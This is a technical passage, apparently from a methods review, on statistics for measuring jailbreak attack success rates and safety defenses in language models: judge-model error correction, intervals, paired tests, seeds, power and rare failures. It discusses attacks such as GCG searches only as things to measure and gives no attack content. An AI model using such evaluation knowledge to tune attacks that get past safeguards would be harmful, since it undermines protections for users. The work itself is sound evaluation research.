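| TPR 60%, FPR 40% | 27.5 points | 6.8 points | 5.0 points |

The standard errors show that an accurate judge makes the estimate from a given number of human labels more precise. With the judge from model B, adding 400 automated verdicts to 100 human labels does not improve the estimate, and correcting the verdicts by the judge's error rates is worse than discarding them. That correction is useless when the judge's accuracy is near chance. Lee and colleagues also show that, for a judge with the same accuracy *q* on harmful and harmless responses, the correction requires on the order of 2*q*/(2*q* − 1)² labels before it reliably reduces bias, which is about 3 labels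 for an accuracy of 90%, 110 for 55% and 2,550 for 51%.

Correcting for the judge's error rates works even if the labeled set and the evaluation contain different proportions of harmful responses, but the judge's true and false positive rates must be the same in both. Applied to the MLCommons results, this correction gives an impossible unsafe rate of −42% under attack. Correcting by precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, is more fragile because precision changes with the proportion of harmful responses even when the judge's error rates stay the same.

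The safest labeled set is therefore a random sample of the responses under evaluation, drawn separately for each method. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance for each target model and attack, and Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for any new attack or defense. Such checks can change a conclusion, as in a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Beyer and colleagues reanalyzed. However, a sample of 100 leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 50 of the labeled responses are harmless and the judge labels them all correctly, the 95% upper limit on its FPR is 5.8%. If errors are independent, a judge with that FPR would give a perfectly safe model a best-of-50 attack success rate of 95%.

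### Several judges and clearer criteria

Adding judges costs less than adding human labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three judge models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. If the judges' errors had been independent and equal in size, the reduction would have been about 42%, so the judges shared few errors on those tasks.

The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often made the same errors. For three of them, overall accuracy was between 51% and 59%, but it fell to between 17% and 30% on responses that all the other judges had mislabeled. If the errors had been independent, accuracy would not have fallen. On several requests the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong, so a majority vote would also have been wrong. Reporting each judge's result separately, as Beyer and colleagues recommend, at least shows whether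 a ranking depends on the judge.

The same study proposes testing on the 41 requests that judges handled best, for which average accuracy was 70%. The researchers used the same labels to choose these requests and to measure that accuracy, so accuracy on new responses would probably be lower. Leaving out the other requests also changes the estimand, and a method that is stronger on easily judged requests may not be stronger on the rest.

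Some disagreement comes from unclear criteria rather than from the judges. For example, whether useless bomb-making instructions count as a successful attack depends on whether the criterion is compliance or usefulness. *GuidedBench*, which reviewed 37 jailbreak studies, found that existing evaluation systems lack criteria for individual requests. Its own guidelines for each question reduced the variance between evaluators by at least 76%, which cuts their typical disagreement by about half. This result does not measure accuracy, because evaluators who follow the same guidelines can share an error if the guidelines are wrong.

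## Tests and intervals for the difference between two methods

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, a researcher has to check whether the gap between two success rates is larger than chance would produce. The right test depends on whether both methods were evaluated on the same requests, how similar those requests are, and how many responses and runs there are.

### One success rate

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. It also calculates the standard error from the observed rate instead of the unknown true rate. Both approximations are poor with few requests or with rates near 0% or 100%. If an attack fails on all 50 requests, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even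 though an attack with a small chance of success could also fail 50 times.

Two other intervals avoid this. The Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes in *n* independent attempts. It leaves out a true rate only if a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5% at that rate. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error separately for each candidate rate *p*. It contains every *p* for which

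|observed rate − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* )

| Successes | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 of 150 | 42.0% to 58.0% | 42.1% to 57.9% | 41.7% to 58.3% |
| 9 of 10 | 71.4% to 108.6% | 59.6% to 98.2% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 2 of 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |

The choice hardly matters for 75 successes in 150 requests, but it matters a lot for a strong defense tested on a small set.

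Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each and true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. This is an average over all true rates, and the interval does worse at the extremes. If an attack's true success rate is 2%, all 100 requests in a test will fail 13% of the time. The interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so its coverage cannot exceed 87%.

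The exact interval has at least 95% coverage at every true rate, but it is often wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* requests, the posterior distribution of the true rate is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *n* − *s*, and the interval covers its middle 95%. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but the public sets of harmful requests are much smaller.

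### Two rates from separate requests

When two methods faced different requests, or when a paper reports only totals, researchers can compare the rates with a z-test. It divides the difference by a standard error based on the pooled rate *r*, the success rate of both methods together:

z = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / √( *r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

For 60 and 50 successes on 100 requests each, z is 1.42 and the p-value is about 0.16. (The version in the first section did not pool the rates and gave 0.15.) With the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, the same counts give a probability of about 92% that the first attack has the higher true rate. Both calculations treat the two sets of outcomes as independent.

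Beyer and colleagues applied the z-test in *Position* to a published claim that OpenAI's o1 refuses more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than existing models, using counts they estimated from a figure. On StrongREJECT, o1 handled 274 of 313 harmful requests correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled 247, for a p-value of 0.004. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, o1 answered 232 and Claude answered 222, for a p-value of 0.12. The public data alone therefore did not establish both improvements, although Beyer and colleagues consider the claim well supported by OpenAI's larger internal tests. When human labels replaced the automated judge on StrongREJECT, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the p-value rose to 0.38.

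### The same requests for both methods

Most papers run both methods on the same requests, which allows a paired comparison. Some requests are harder than others for every attack, and subtracting one method's result from the other's on each request removes much of this shared variation.

McNemar's test compares two attacks on the same requests when each outcome is either success or failure. Requests on which both attacks succeed or both fail provide no evidence about which is better, so the test uses only the requests on which they disagree. If the attacks are equally strong, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. The p-value is the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did.

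The totals of 60 and 50 can arise from very different patterns:

| | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 40 | 48 |
| Only attack A succeeds | 20 | 12 |
| Only attack B succeeds | 10 | 2 |
| Both attacks fail | 30 | 38 |
| p-value, unpaired z-test | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| p-value, exact McNemar test | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| p-value, mid-p McNemar test | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −1 to 21 points | 3 to 17 points |

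In the second pattern, attack A breaks all but 2 of the requests that attack B breaks, plus 12 others. A 12-to-2 split would be rare in 14 fair coin tosses, while a 20-to-10 split in 30 tosses is less unusual. If the two attacks' outcomes were unrelated, about 30 requests would break only under A and about 20 only under B, and pairing would bring almost no benefit.

The intervals in the last row use a standard error for the difference that depends on the disagreements. If *b* requests favor one method and *c* the other,

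SE of the difference = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

This gives 5.4 points for the first pattern and 3.6 for the second, compared with 7.0 for the unpaired formula.

The exact version of McNemar's test adds up binomial probabilities. The asymptotic version calculates z = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) and uses the normal distribution. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports how often each version produces a false positive at the 5% level in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's false positive rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%, so it misses real differences unnecessarily. The mid-p test's rate averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every scenario. The asymptotic test's rate averaged 4.3% and sometimes exceeded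 5%, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version of McNemar's test and advise against ever reporting the exact version or the asymptotic version with a "continuity correction". *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a program for comparing language models. The program's McNemar function uses the two versions that Fagerland and colleagues advise against, the exact one for fewer than 25 disagreements and the continuity-corrected one for larger numbers, so its p-values are somewhat larger than necessary.

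Paired tests require the result for each request, which many papers do not publish. In the XSTest example, o1 failed on 18 prompts and Claude on 28. If Claude failed on all 18 of o1's prompts and 10 others, the asymptotic McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.002. If the models had no failures in common, it gives 0.14. Readers cannot tell from the totals how many failures the models shared. Chandrahas also had only total scores when reanalyzing nine models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. In an unpaired test, three of the eight gaps between neighboring ranks were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A paired test might have shown some of those three gaps to be significant.

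### Averaging responses as well as pairing

When each request gets several responses, its outcome is a fraction rather than a success or failure. Miller recommends taking the difference between the two methods' average scores on each request and treating the *n* differences as a single sample. The standard error of the mean difference is then their standard deviation divided by √*n*. Alternatively, a paired permutation test randomly swaps the two methods' labels within requests, repeats this many times, and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one.

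The benefit of averaging depends on which noise remains after pairing. Subtracting the two methods' scores partly cancels prompt noise if the same requests are difficult for both methods, but it does not cancel response noise, because the two methods' responses are separate random draws. Wang measured both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that paired response noise was usually larger than paired prompt noise.

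One of Wang's examples is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical models that solve about half of them, the gap needed for a p-value of 0.05 is:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one response | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged responses | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one response | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged responses | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

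A fall in the standard error from 4 points to 1 or 2 implies that response noise made up at least about three quarters of the paired variance. The rows with one response also illustrate a rule of thumb from the same study, that the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. With 100 requests and rates near 50%, the standard error would be 5 points for a paired difference and 7 for an unpaired one.

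These results come from capability tests, which score whether an answer is correct, and Wang leaves open how well they carry over to other evaluations. The gain may be smaller for jailbreaks, for two reasons. Two language models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same problems, but two attacks that work in different ways may succeed on different requests. Response noise may also be a smaller part of the total. In the attacks on coding agents in *V³AST-Bench*, it was about a fifth of the variance of a single score. If two attacks both had that split, response noise would exceed prompt noise in their paired difference only if their success probabilities correlated above 0.75 across cases. Researchers can measure this by collecting a few responses per request before deciding how many more to collect.

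### Several results from one request

McNemar's test and the paired standard error treat requests as independent. This assumption fails when a study tests several paraphrases of each request or records several sampled responses per request as separate rows, because rows that share a request tend to have the same outcome.

Clustered standard errors account for this. Miller groups the rows into clusters, here one per request. For a comparison of two methods, each row holds the difference between them, and its deviation is that difference minus the average difference. Then

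SE = (1/*n*) × √( sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)² )

where *n* is the number of rows. If the rows in a cluster are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they move together, the deviations add up. In Miller's measurements on Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on one reading test and 3.05 times on another. On a set of math problems translated into several languages, it was 1.88 times as large.

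When all clusters have *m* rows and the correlation between rows in a cluster is *ρ*, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). For 100 requests with five paraphrases each and a success rate of 50%, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the 500 rows. The correct value is 3.9 points if the correlation is 0.5, and 5.0 points, the same as for 100 rows, if all paraphrases of a request always have the same outcome.

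The same problem arises when a paper tests a defense against five attacks on 100 requests and pools the 500 results. Clustering by request solves part of the problem. But if the paper claims that the defense works against attacks in general, the five attacks are also a small sample, and one may succeed on most requests while the others fail. Reporting each attack separately avoids the pooling but requires more comparisons.

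Clustered standard errors also need a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with math problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of scores between draws was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 different templates and 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which is similar to using clustered standard errors, raised this to 85%. In a test with programming tasks, resampling gave 53% coverage with tasks from two software projects and 0% with tasks from one, because variation between projects cannot be estimated from a single project.

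To correct the ordinary interval, Qiu estimated the correlation from other data and widened the interval by the factor above. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for one-shot scores. For best-of-16 scores, coverage reached only 85% and 76% in the two most concentrated designs, so the correction may not be reliable for best-of-K attack success rates.

### The bootstrap

Many attack studies have two sources of variation that cross each other, because several trained models or search runs all face the same requests. The bootstrap handles such designs by simulating repetitions of the study from its own data:

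1. Draw requests at random from the study's list, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all. Use the same drawn requests for both methods, which preserves the pairing, and draw close copies of a request together as a block.
2. For each method, draw runs with replacement from that method's training or search runs, again as many as in the original. Apply each drawn run to all the drawn requests, because an unusually strong run affects all of them.
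3. Look up the results for these requests and runs, and calculate the difference between the two success rates.
4. Repeat the first three steps about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

The responses stay with their request and run. Drawing them again would count response noise more than once.

Leaving out a level when resampling changes what the interval describes. If a researcher resamples only requests, the interval applies to the particular models that were trained, not to the training recipe. In the earlier example of a defense with a standard deviation of 4 points between training runs, the standard error with five trained models and 100 requests was 4.5 points. Resampling only requests would give about 4.1 points, and resampling only runs would give at most 2.0. With 500 requests, the full standard error is 2.6 points, and resampling only requests gives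 1.8.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where the formula gives the same answer. The bootstrap is useful for designs like the one above and for statistics without a simple formula, but it does not solve the problem of small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in much the same way as intervals based on the normal approximation. If an attack fails on all 50 requests, every resample also contains 50 failures, so the interval is again 0% to 0%.

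### Intervals from three seeds

The same weakness is severe for runs, because many papers have only three. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, the attack on the instruction-trained Llama model was run with three seeds and succeeded on 42%, 56% and 65% of 100 requests. The average is 54% and the standard deviation is 11.6 points, so the standard error of the average is 11.6/√3, or 6.7 points.

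Because the standard deviation is estimated from only three runs, the interval needs a larger multiplier than the usual 1.96. Student's t-distribution gives 4.30 for three runs, so the interval is 54% ± 29 points, or roughly 26% to 83%. Multiplying by 1.96 would give 54% ± 13 points.

A bootstrap of the three values gives an interval of 42% to 65%. The average of a resample cannot lie outside the range of the observed values, and 1 in 27 resamples (3.7%) consists of three copies of the lowest value, so the 2.5% cutoff falls on that value. If a recipe's results are spread symmetrically around their mean, all three values land on the same side of the mean 25% of the time, and the interval then misses it. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the mean only 75% of the time.

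The t-interval narrows quickly with the first few additional runs:

| Runs | Multiplier | Half-width if the observed standard deviation is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 36 points |
| 3 | 4.30 | 9.9 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.9 points |

The t-interval assumes that results from different runs are independent and roughly normally distributed. Results are not normally distributed if a defense usually holds but occasionally fails completely, and three runs in which it holds would give a narrow, misleading interval. Because all runs use the same requests, the interval also omits the variation that comes from the choice of requests.

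Three seeds per method can be enough to detect a large difference, even when the intervals are wide. *DACE* also measured its two safety training methods with three seeds each, and a t-interval for the gap between them is about 12.8 ± 3.3 points, far from zero.

Pairing runs by seed number is usually a mistake. The study with the 42%, 56% and 65% rates used the same three seeds for the base version of the model, where the rates were 66%, 60% and 55%. Treating equal seeds as pairs raises the standard error of the difference from 7.4 points to 9.9, because the seeds that gave higher rates for one model happened to give lower rates for the other. Pairing helps only if the shared element affects both methods in the same direction, as a difficult request does, and a seed number has no such common effect on two different models.

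### Overlapping intervals and equivalence

Readers often compare two methods by checking whether their intervals overlap. Intervals that do not overlap imply a significant difference, but overlapping intervals do not rule one out. Greenland and colleagues give an example of two overlapping 95% intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, whose difference has a p-value of 0.03.

Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the methods is significant, because standard errors combine as squares. The intervals stop overlapping when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), but the difference is already significant when the gap exceeds 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²). With equal standard errors, these thresholds are 3.9 and 2.8 standard errors. For example, suppose two methods have success rates of 50% and 58%, each measured on 400 separate requests. Their intervals, 45% to 55% and 53% to 63%,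 overlap, but the p-value for the difference is 0.02. Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that judging by overlap matches a test at the 5% level most closely with 84% intervals.

With paired data, separate intervals are an even poorer guide, so the interval to report is the one for the difference. Suppose that one attack breaks 50 of 100 requests, and another breaks the same 50 and eight more. The second rate, 58%, lies inside the first attack's interval of 40% to 60%. But the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.008, because the second attack succeeds on all eight requests where the results differ.

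A claim that two methods perform equally well needs an equivalence test, because a non-significant difference does not show this. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain the usual procedure of two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a difference above the upper margin, and the other whether they rule out a difference below the lower margin. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the methods count as equivalent, which happens exactly when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margins.

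With a margin of 5 points in either direction, the possible outcomes include these:

| Data | Difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 44 successes on 100 separate requests each | 1 point | −10.6 to 12.6 | Inconclusive |
| 400 shared requests, disagreements split 12 to 8 | 1 point | −0.8 to 2.8 | Equivalent |
| 2,000 shared requests, disagreements split 60 to 30 | 1.5 points | 0.7 to 2.3 | Equivalent, but significantly different |

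The results in the last row are consistent, because a large study can detect a difference that is too small to matter. Wang raises the same issue with averaging, where enough responses per question will make even a very small consistent difference significant. In the XSTest comparison of o1 and Claude, by contrast, the 90% interval runs from about −0.2 to 8.2 points, so the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

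Equivalence tests suit the common claim that a defense leaves a model's usefulness intact. Often only one of the two tests is necessary, because nobody objects if the defense makes the model more useful. The margin needs a justification, and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing it on the smallest effect of interest and specifying it in advance. A margin of 5 percentage points may be reasonable for success rates near 50%, but it would treat defenses with rates of 0.5% and 4% as equivalent, although the second lets through eight times as many attacks. When successes are rare, a margin for the ratio of the two rates makes more sense.

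### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model combines several of these corrections in one analysis. For an attack study, it might describe the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as the sum of effects of the method, the request and the run. It treats the request effects as draws from one distribution and the run effects as draws from another, and estimates the spread of each along with the difference between methods. The estimate for a request with few responses also uses data from the other requests, so one lucky success does not count as proof that the request is easy. The model can also handle unequal numbers of responses and groups of similar requests.

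Bowyer and colleagues tested a simpler hierarchical model for grouped questions, in which each group's success rate varies around a common average. It was the only method they compared that had the right coverage at all sample sizes. Clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. But the comparison favored the hierarchical model, because they simulated the data from the same model that the analysis assumed.

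Three training runs provide as little information about the spread between runs to a hierarchical model as to a t-interval, so the model's result depends heavily on the prior, the range of spreads the researcher considers plausible beforehand. Measurements from earlier experiments with similar recipes can justify a narrower prior, much as Qiu took the correlation from other data. Without such measurements, a narrow interval from three runs mostly reflects the researcher's assumption, and the researcher should show how the interval changes under a wider prior.

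## How large a study must be to detect a gain

Even the right test will usually miss a real gain if the study has too few requests or runs. Researchers can calculate this risk before running the study if they have a rough idea of the noise and the size of the gain they hope to find.

### Power and the minimum detectable difference

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest real difference that a study would detect with a chosen probability, or power, usually 80%.

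Suppose that the true difference between two success rates is δ, and that estimates from repeated studies follow a normal distribution around δ with standard deviation SE. A result is significant at the 5% level if the estimate is more than 1.96 SE from zero. In 80% of studies the estimate is above δ − 0.84 SE. Power therefore reaches 80% when δ − 0.84 SE equals 1.96 SE, or

δ = 2.8 × SE

Inserting the standard error for two separately measured rates, with *n* requests per method, and solving for *n* gives

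*n* = 7.85 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. For success rates near 50%, the results are:

| Requests per method | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 11 points |
| 400 (HarmBench, text only) | 10 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points |
| 4,360 | 3 points |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many requests. With 100 requests per method, the power to detect a true gain of 10 points is 29%, so about seven in ten such studies would miss it.

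### Pairing and extreme rates

A paired comparison needs fewer requests if the two methods tend to succeed on the same ones. If D is the share of requests on which their outcomes differ, the formula becomes

*n* = 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ²

| Share of requests with different outcomes | Detectable with 100 requests | Detectable with 400 requests | Requests to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated outcomes) | 19 points | 10 points | 1,562 |
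| 30% | 15 points | 8 points | 934 |
| 20% | 12 points | 6 points | 620 |

Success rates near 0% or 100% also vary less, which makes a gap of a given number of points easier to detect. But the gaps that matter there are smaller too. The next table gives the unpaired sample size for detecting a defense that halves the success rate:

| Success rate without and with the defense | Requests per method |
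|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 55 |
| 20% and 10% | 196 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,316 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also arrives at 4,670 for the last case. In simulations of that case, power was 18.7% with HarmBench's 400 text requests and 22.6% with AdvBench's 520. These values match a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided test would have about 13% and 15% power, respectively. Kaur assumes a harm rate of 1%; at 8%, four of the eight request sets in the study had adequate power.

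### Power in language-processing research

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, used simulation to estimate the power of typical experiments in language processing. For a comparison of two models' accuracy, they assumed a true gain and a share of test items on which the models agree, generated many sets of artificial results with those properties, and ran McNemar's test on each. The power is the share of simulated studies with a significant result in the right direction. Where they did not have both models' answers, they predicted the agreement and the typical gain from earlier results.

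They applied this to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, using 14 papers. On the three smallest tests, the average claimed improvement was well below the minimum detectable difference. For example, it was 0.57 points on a sentiment test with 1,821 items, where a study could reliably detect only differences of at least 1.02 points. They estimated that 46% of all the reported improvements came from comparisons with adequate power. This estimate is based on published gains, which are often too large, so the true share may be lower.

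Studies with human raters had similar problems. Of 117 comparisons from one 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer. With three raters per item, the most common design, 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That threshold applies at the noise levels typical of most of the datasets Card and colleagues examined.

Their accuracy calculation uses one set of answers per model, so it does not separate response noise or include training-run noise. Miller added a term for repeated responses and a formula that replaces the simulation. Chandrahas provides a program that calculates power and lets users adjust how much difficulty the models share, but describes that adjustment as only indicative. For training runs, *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) had already explained how to choose the number of seeds for a t-test or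 a bootstrap in reinforcement learning.

### Why significant gains are often too large

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 100 requests per method and rates near 50%, an estimated difference must exceed 13.9 points to be significant. If the true gain is 5 points, any statistically significant gain the study reports will be at least 2.8 times the true value.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define two measures of this problem. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The sign error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. For a true gain of 5 points, the values are:

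| Requests per method | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Sign error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 3.4 | 3.5% |
| 400 | 29% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 800 | 52% | 1.4 | below 0.1% |
| 1,570 | 80% | 1.1 | below 0.1% |

In the first row, the statistically significant estimates average about 17 points. A later team that planned its study around this figure would calculate that it needed only about 130 requests per method, and with that few it would probably miss the true gain of 5 points.

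Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents had 56% girls among their first-born children and the others had 48%. The 8-point gap was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference would be well below 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant result from this design would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large on average.

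The power calculation needs a plausible estimate of the true effect from outside the study. Using the observed gain instead makes a study that found a large gain by chance look well powered. There may be little evidence about a new defense, but gains from similar methods, preferably measured in large studies, give a range of effects to try.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures help neither to design studies nor to interpret results. It recommends testing against a minimum effect, which requires researchers to rule out gains too small to matter. If gains below 3 points do not matter, an estimate from 100 requests per method would have to exceed about 17 points instead of 14. This prevents claims about trivial gains, but the estimates that pass the stricter test overstate a small true gain even more, so a reader who sees only those estimates still needs to know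 how large the study was.

### Adding runs to the calculation

More requests cannot make up for too few runs when the claim is about a training recipe or a search procedure. Suppose that each method has R runs, and that every run gives K responses to each of the same *n* requests. The standard error of the difference is approximately

SE = √( 2τ²/R + ω²/*n* + 2σ²/(*n*RK) )

Here τ is the standard deviation between runs and σ² is each method's response variance. The paired prompt variance, ω², measures how much the difference between the two methods' success probabilities varies across requests. Dropping the first term and setting R = 1 gives Miller's formula. The full formula assumes that a strong run is stronger by about the same amount on every request.

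If τ is 5 points, the first term alone gives a standard error of 7.1 points with one run per method and 3.2 points with five. The next table adds the other terms, with ω² = 0.16, σ² = 0.05 and one response per run:

| Runs per method | Requests | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8.7 points | 24 points |
| 1 | unlimited | 7.1 points | 20 points |
| 5 | 100 | 5.3 points | 15 points |
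| 5 | 400 | 3.8 points | 11 points |
| 5 | unlimited | 3.2 points | 9 points |
| 16 | unlimited | 1.8 points | 5 points |

The differences in the last column are somewhat too small because they treat τ as known. If most of the noise comes from variation between runs, a comparison with five runs per method needs a true gain of about 3.2 standard errors, instead of 2.8, for 80% power. With one run per method, the data contain no information about τ.

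*What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. It calculates that detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, while a gain of 3 points takes 44 and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a standard deviation of about 4.4 points between seeds when fine-tuning a model to reason in Greek. Two seeds gave scores 7.5 points apart, a larger difference than any tested change to the data or recipe produced. Detecting the study's largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

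Neither study measured attack success rates. In Fraser and colleagues' experiment on refusals after fine-tuning, 4 points was probably near the upper end, and some safety recipes vary much less. The required number of runs is proportional to τ², so a recipe with a standard deviation of 1 point needs a twenty-fifth as many runs as one with a standard deviation of 5 points.

### Dividing a budget after a pilot

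If the total number of responses is fixed and new requests take no extra effort to obtain, the best design uses one response per request. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this from the variance formula. More responses per request would mean fewer requests, and only adding requests reduces both kinds of noise.

Requests do have a cost, however, because someone has to write and check them, and an attack may have to run a separate search for each. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, include this cost. If a request costs *c*ₚ before any response and each response costs *c*ᵣ, the most precise estimate of one rate for a given budget uses

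K = √( (response variance / prompt variance) × (*c*ₚ / *c*ᵣ) )

responses per request. With a response variance of 0.05 and a prompt variance of 0.16, repetition starts to pay when a request costs more than about three responses.

A 500-step GCG search takes about as much compute as 46,000 responses, at an estimated 92 responses per step. The formula then gives an optimum of about 120 responses to the final prompt, but five achieve four-fifths of the possible reduction in variance. Even unlimited responses would narrow the interval by only 13%, because the prompt noise remains. Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit when 16 models each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the typical model and by at most 23%, since about 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs.

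Repetition can help more in a paired comparison. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten responses per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The example assumes that success probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes response noise large. With the variances from the table of runs above and no training-run noise, the same change would reduce the minimum detectable difference only from 10.2 to 8.2 points.

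Training runs compete with requests for the same budget. Suppose that training one model costs as much as testing 200 requests, and that each method has a budget equal to 2,000 tested requests:

| Runs per method | Requests per run | SE if runs vary by 5 points | SE if runs vary by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 7.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 2 | 800 | 5.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 300 | 4.3 points | 2.6 points |
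| 5 | 200 | 4.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 8 | 50 | 6.4 points | 5.9 points |

With noisy training, four or five runs are best. With stable training, two runs are as good as one and give some indication of the noise. A small pilot can show which case applies. For example, a team might train three models per method, collect two or three responses to each of 50 requests, estimate the variances, and compare the designs that fit its budget. Three runs of each of two methods, analyzed together, still leave a 95% interval for τ from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value, so the team should try several values of τ when comparing designs. It should not treat the pilot's observed gain as the true gain, because small studies often overstate it.

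Messing tested planning of this kind on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, with a fixed number of model calls. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a design based on a 30-question pilot. That design first added questions and, when none were left, varied the wording of the instructions. On the safety benchmark where judges caused most of the variance, using fewer test items and more judges would have reduced the standard error by 9% at the same cost.

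### Rare failures

If an attack fails on all 100 requests, its true success rate can still be about 3%. At a rate of 3%, the chance of no successes in 100 independent requests is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so 3% is roughly the one-sided 95% upper limit. For *n* requests with no successes, this limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 requests, it is 0.57%.

Kaur uses the term false certification for a test that finds no failures in a model that has a given failure rate. If the model responds harmfully to one request in 1,000, the probability that a test finds no failures is 73% with StrongREJECT's 313 requests and 59% with AdvBench's 520. Reducing that probability below 5% takes about 3,000 requests, or 299 if the failure rate is 1%.

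A result with no failures can be strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. With 520 requests, such a result is almost 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. These calculations assume independent requests. If requests come in groups of 25 variants with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 requests provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

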